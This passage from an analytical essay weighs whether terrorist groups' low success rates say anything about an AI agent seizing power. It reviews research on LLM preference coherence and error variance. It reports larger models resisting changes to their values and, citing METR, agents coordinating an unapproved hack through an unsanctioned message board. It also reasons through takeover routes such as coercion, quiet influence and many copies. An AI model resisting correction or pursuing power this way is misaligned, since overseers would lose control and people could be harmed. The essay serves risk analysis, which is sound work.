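The first premise needs some care, because most groups in the record couldn't kill many people. Only 39 percent of the organizations that Asal and Rethemeyer studied had killed anyone. The deadliest groups were mostly large, and groups with more than 10,000 members won over 25 percent of the time in Jones and Libicki's count. An argument about groups able to kill many people should therefore probably start from a success rate higher than 4 or 10 percent.

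The second premise assumes that an AI agent is like any other group, but an agent might plan better than any group and run as thousands of copies. It would also depend on computers and electricity that its opponents control.

The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. Even if killing people rarely brings power, an AI agent might gain power by making money, winning people's trust or breaking into computer systems. Suppose it had a 5 percent chance of success through terrorism and a 20 percent chance through quietly building influence. A competent agent would choose the quiet method, so its chance of gaining power would be 20 percent. Terrorist groups are evidence only about an agent that tries to gain power by killing.

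### Who makes this argument

Few writers on AI risk draw this inference explicitly. The nearest example is a comment under *The Bullseye Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argues against AI doom. The commenter puts human and AI agents in the same class and thinks that, to take control of the world, a single rogue agent would have to be better than the vast majority of other agents, which is extremely unlikely because specialists have an advantage. This argument doesn't rely on the terrorist record. Someone else replied that the comparison with people fails, since AI systems might overtake even the best human specialists without specializing.

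In Scientific American, a researcher described a related hypothesis, that humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to wipe them out. The researcher's team set out to test this hypothesis, and it was not their finding. It also concerns extinction, and an AI agent could take power without killing everyone.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the history of terrorism to predict what human terrorists will do with AI. It expects AI to help some individual terrorists, with less dramatic results than pessimists fear, and notes that terrorist groups have rarely been as innovative as people imagine. Predicting how familiar actors will use a new tool is safer than predicting how a new kind of actor will behave. Even so, the tool could matter a great deal. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that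 technical, financial and logistical barriers have kept nuclear and biological weapons in the hands of a few states, and that AI could speed up the development of powerful new weapons. A future group might then be able to kill far more people than any past group, though it would still have to turn the killing into political success.

Other writers reach the opposite conclusion. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game whose players largely agreed that a rogue superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would probably outmaneuver everyone else. The game shows only what the players found plausible, since nobody had to carry out a real plan. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 essay written partly with AI, looks for historical cases in which one side had a decisive advantage, and argues that such an advantage can make formal checks and balances practically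 irrelevant.

People often cite the European conquest of the Americas as a precedent for what a capable AI agent could do. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI objected that the Europeans weren't smarter than the people they conquered. They had guns and brought diseases, and without modern tools they would have needed decades to build guns. On this view, an intelligent AI agent without weapons or factories would also need time to acquire them, and people could use that time to stop it.

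The choice of precedent creates another selection effect. People remember successful conquests better than failed expeditions, so a writer who compares AI to conquerors will find a high success rate, while one who compares it to terrorists will find a low one. Choosing between the comparisons requires knowing how strong the AI agent would be relative to its opponents, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

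### What the record does to the odds

Whether the second premise holds depends partly on why terrorist groups fail. Under the tactic explanation, a capable AI agent that killed civilians would fail for the same reason the groups did. Under the actor explanation, it might do much better. Write $T$ for the tactic explanation, $A$ for the actor explanation and $E$ for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the evidence:

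$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid A)}$$

The last fraction measures how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. The calculation below uses illustrative numbers and treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive, though both can be partly true.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the tactic explanation is right | Chance if the actor explanation is right | Odds afterward, tactic to actor |
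|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 1 |
| Terrorist groups seldom win | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 |
| Groups that use terrorism do worse than equally strong groups that don't | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 |

The raw record doesn't favor either explanation, because both predict it, and adding more defeats wouldn't change that. If each explanation predicts that 4 percent of groups will win, then 27 victories among 648 groups are equally likely under both, and so would be 270 among 6,480.

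A comparison that controls for strength, such as Fortna's, does shift the odds, because the actor explanation predicts that the gap between groups that use terrorism and groups that don't should mostly disappear. In the table, the chance of seeing the gap under the actor explanation is still 30 percent, because the measures of strength are crude and a trait such as poor discipline could also produce a gap. Someone who finds poor discipline more convincing might put that chance at 45 percent, which would make the odds only 4 to 3.

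A second study showing a similar gap should double the odds again only if its evidence is independent of the first study's. Abrahms's 125 campaigns and Fortna's 104 rebel groups include some of the same organizations, and an unmeasured trait that biased one comparison could also bias the other.

Odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the tactic explanation also change the forecast for an AI agent less than one might expect. Suppose a capable agent using terrorism would succeed 5 percent of the time if the tactic explanation is right and 30 percent of the time if the actor explanation is right. At even odds, its overall chance of success is 17.5 percent. At 2 to 1, it is about 13 percent, and at 10 to 1, about 7 percent. Most of the 13 percent comes from the actor explanation, even though it is the less likely one. A forecaster therefore needs an estimate of how well a capable agent would do if the actor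 explanation is right, and the terrorist record provides very little evidence about that.

### Which causes of failure an AI agent would share

Terrorist groups fail partly because of how their targets respond, and anyone who killed civilians to force a concession would face the same response. They also fail for reasons specific to the groups themselves.

| Cause of failure | Where it lies | Would a capable AI agent share it? |
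|---|---|---|
| The public takes the killing as proof that the attacker wants to destroy it | Target | Probably |
| The government doubts that a concession would end the attacks | Mostly target | Probably, unless the agent could prove that it would stop |
| The demand would cost the government more than the attacks do | Target | Yes, if it demanded power |
| The victims can't meet the demand | Target | Yes |
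| The group has few members and no territory | Actor | Not necessarily, but it would need computers and electricity |
| Leaders can't control members | Actor | Only if its copies disagreed or made different mistakes |
| Members value company more than results | Actor | There is no particular reason to expect it |
| Mainly people who overestimate their chances take up terrorism | Actor | Less so if it judged its chances well |

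The public might judge an AI agent more harshly than a human group. In Abrahms's hostage experiment, readers inferred extreme aims from the killings alone. People would know even less about what an AI agent wanted, and many of them have heard that AI might try to destroy humanity. Godefroidt suggested that reactions to terrorism depend partly on whether the attackers are outsiders, and an AI agent would be an extreme outsider. Nobody has tested whether people would judge an AI agent more harshly, but it would be easy to run a version of the hostage experiment with an AI agent as the kidnapper.

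The size of the demand matters too. Under the earlier inequality, a government concedes when the harm it expects, multiplied by the chance that a concession would end the attacks, exceeds what it would lose by giving in. Suppose an AI agent could threaten harm of 1,000, five times as much as the strongest group in the earlier example. If the agent's demand meant a loss of 30 for the government, the government should concede even if it saw only a 4 percent chance that the attacks would stop. If the agent demanded control of the country, a loss of 900, the government would have to be more than 90 percent sure. It would probably be much less sure than that, because it couldn't take back control if the agent broke its promise.

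An AI agent able to threaten enormous harm might therefore win small concessions that no terrorist group could get, and still fail to win power in one step. Small concessions could add up, but a government that noticed the pattern would count the later demands as a reason to refuse the first one.

Killing people could also hurt an AI agent in a way it doesn't hurt a terrorist group. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that can't replace all human workers depends on a constant supply of electricity and on a few data centers, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off. Most rebels need local civilians for food and recruits, while such an agent would need people to run power stations. The essay also argues that an AI that began building its own robotic infrastructure would provoke an attack before it finished. This dependence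 would matter less for an agent with copies in many countries or with human allies who kept its machines running.

The causes of failure that lie in the groups themselves look easier for a capable AI agent to avoid. *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, an essay by Gwern, argues that most terrorists are incompetent and impulsive, prepare badly and choose needlessly difficult attacks such as bombings. If that is the main reason terrorism fails, a competent AI agent would have little trouble doing better. But the essay is mostly about how few people terrorists kill, and an agent that killed more people might make the public even less willing to make a deal with it.

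Better judgment would also weaken the selection effect among leaders. In the earlier example, leaders' estimates of their chances ranged from 0 to 10 percent, and only those with estimates above 8 percent took up terrorism. If AI agents' estimates ranged from 4 to 6 percent, none would do so. But copies of the same model would probably make much the same estimate, so if that estimate were wrong, they might all act on it.

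The trade-off between control and secrecy might also be easier for an AI agent. An agent working with identical copies of itself might need to supervise them less. But the copies would still have to coordinate, and computers keep extensive records that their owners could read if they knew to look.

### Beyond every case on record

Even a perfect study of terrorist groups would cover only the range of strength that those groups had. Many different curves can fit the cases in that range and disagree about what happens beyond it. Here is an invented example, with strength measured on a scale where every group in the record scores between 0 and 3, and an AI agent scores 40. Suppose two researchers propose different formulas for the percentage of attempts that succeed at strength $k$:

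$$S_1 = \frac{20k}{k+9} \qquad\qquad S_2 = 2k$$

| Strength | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 6% |
| 40 | 16% | 80% |

A researcher would need about 4,000 groups at the top of the scale to reliably tell 5 percent from 6 percent. RAND's list has 648, most of them tiny. The record therefore can't show which of the two formulas is right, though they give completely different predictions for the AI agent.

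Extrapolating from terrorist groups to a capable AI agent is hard because strength isn't a single scale. Terrorist groups have differed in size, money, territory and discipline, but none could copy its best member a thousand times or work without sleep, and none depended entirely on its enemy for electricity. Because the groups don't vary in these traits, the record contains no trend that could be extended to an AI agent.

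We can extend the range of strength by looking at states, which have been far stronger than any terrorist group. Horowitz and Reiter found that states' bombing campaigns did no better when the target's civilians were vulnerable, which suggests that strength alone doesn't make punishing civilians work. That makes the first formula, in which extra strength brings smaller and smaller gains, look more plausible for attacks meant to force a concession. Some states did win by killing civilians, but mostly in conquests that didn't require the victims' consent.

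The comparison with states holds only in part. Everyone knows who leads a state and what it has promised before, and other governments can punish it for breaking its word. A state also has land and an economy, while an AI agent would begin with neither. Some of these differences would make it harder for an AI agent to bargain, and others to hold what it took. An agent that had already become as strong as a state would have gained power before it attacked anyone, so the important question would be how it gained that power.

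### Whether AI models have consistent preferences

Abrahms argued that many terrorist groups lack coherence. An AI agent with no lasting aims would resemble such a group, and might do a lot of damage without getting closer to power. Researchers have begun to test how coherent AI systems are, mostly by studying large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text that now run most AI agents.

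In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 openly available models and five proprietary ones to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that could explain a model's choices.

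Their method gives each outcome an average utility and some random variation around it. Write $d$ for the gap between the averages of two outcomes and $s^2$ for the sum of their variances. The model should then pick the outcome with the higher average with probability

$$\Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is 1 and each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the higher-scoring one about 84 percent of the time. If a model's choices contradicted one another, no set of scores would fit them well.

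Larger models' preferences fit a utility function better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one less than 1 percent of the time. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60 percent of the time.

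Larger models tended to give lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power, although a few capable models didn't. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. If these preferences guided behavior, the larger models would have consistent aims that mostly don't include taking power by force.

Critics doubt that the scores mean this much. *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates* summarizes their objections. Experiments by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suggest that the models read some of the questions differently than the researchers intended. A question about which state of the world a model would prefer can be read as asking which news it would rather hear or which result it would bring about. A person might be more pleased to hear of a tax refund than of a stranger's recovery from an illness, but wouldn't let the stranger die to get the refund.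 According to the same summary, the estimates change a great deal with wording, and "utility maximizer" is an overstatement.

A more serious problem for the question of power is that stated preferences may not motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the choice experiment with seven models. The utilities they fitted predicted 94.4 percent of the choices set aside for testing, so the preferences were again consistent. They then gave the models writing tasks and said that if a piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked that outcome near the top in half the cases and near the bottom in the other half.

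The models wrote no better for the outcomes they preferred. Judges who didn't know which piece was which chose the one written for the preferred outcome 51.2 percent of the time, with a margin of error that included 50 percent. The models could have done better, because urging them to make an effort produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time. Consequences could still affect their work. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work written for no stated cause.

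Zhou and Ackerman's result is good evidence that a model can give consistent answers without having consistent motives. But the test had limits. In three of the four categories of outcome, both options saved lives, so even the less preferred one was a good outcome. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and a short piece of writing is very different from months of independent work. A model could also make no extra effort in a competition and still favor certain outcomes when it controls something directly.

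Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found less consistency even in models' answers, though their study, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, concerns people's preferences and not the models' own. They asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates broke rules like this one, and no single set of utilities could reproduce them. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently and still assign them inconsistent values.

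### Whether their mistakes are consistent

Some researchers have studied coherence through mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail by reliably pursuing the wrong thing or by acting unpredictably. They ran a model on the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

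Bias measures how far the average result is from the target, and variance measures how much the results differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 10 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 4 and 16 has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 36, so its error-incoherence is 36/136, or about 0.26.

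Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions it made up a larger share, though that trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

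*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, objects that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. Because it is a fraction, a system that almost never failed could still score as highly incoherent if its few failures varied. RobertM also thinks that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that tests on small models can't support predictions about superintelligence.

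*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* drew a reply in its comments from the researchers whose study it criticized. They accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They defended their main argument, saying that trends measured in small systems have often held in much larger ones, and that unintended behavior is less dangerous when it varies from one run to the next than when it is always the same. That seems right, but they make an exception for a system whose developers train it toward a bad goal by mistake.

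*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer reasoning is linked to more varied answers. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long argument can. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The hot mess paper's comparison of long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

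An agent's chance of gaining power depends on how often it fails, and the fraction of its mistakes that are random doesn't show that. If a plan takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish the plan 37 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will finish it 90 percent of the time. The second agent is more dangerous even if all its mistakes are random and all the first agent's mistakes are consistent.

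Random mistakes are also easier to remove than systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged. If a single attempt has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, averaging nine attempts reduces the variance to 1 and the total error from 10 to 2. The researchers note that an agent often can't average its attempts in the real world, because many actions can't be undone. But it could compare several plans before acting, whereas a terrorist leader can seek second opinions only from people he trusts not to inform on him.

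The tests also gave the models little chance to pursue an aim of their own, since most of the tasks had a known right answer. An agent with hidden aims might answer such questions correctly, and then its aims wouldn't show up as errors. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that "goal-directedness" can mean several things, only some of which imply a drive to control everything. An agent could finish long tasks reliably without any ambition beyond them.

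Evidence from outside the laboratory is starting to appear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many OpenAI agents had spent several days using an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Groups of agents can evidently work together on an attack that nobody approved, but a few days of cooperation doesn't show that they had a political goal or would have kept to one.

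### Two ways to misuse the record

The terrorist record is relevant to AI agents, even though an AI agent would be very different from a terrorist group. Most of the differences concern the attacker, but much of the evidence concerns the people attacked. Abrahms's readers turned against an invented group, and some Israelis moved to the right after attacks by groups whose organization they knew little about. People might well react similarly to attacks by an AI agent, and governments would still have to decide whether to believe a promise to stop. An agent able to kill a million people therefore wouldn't necessarily get whatever it demanded.

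It would also be a mistake to apply the success rates of terrorist groups to AI unchanged. Those rates come mostly from groups with a few dozen members. They also describe single groups, and there could be many AI agents. If 20 agents tried independently and each had a 7 percent chance of success, the middle rate from Jones and Libicki's data, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 77 percent. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since people would learn from the first one and copies of a model would tend to share its weaknesses. Still, the overall risk could be high even if each attempt had a low chance of success.

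A terrorist group that fails politically can still do a lot of harm. Al-Qaida didn't get what it wanted from the September 11 attacks, which killed about 3,000 people and were followed by two wars. An AI agent that attacked people could kill far more than 3,000 before it was switched off, even if it gained nothing.
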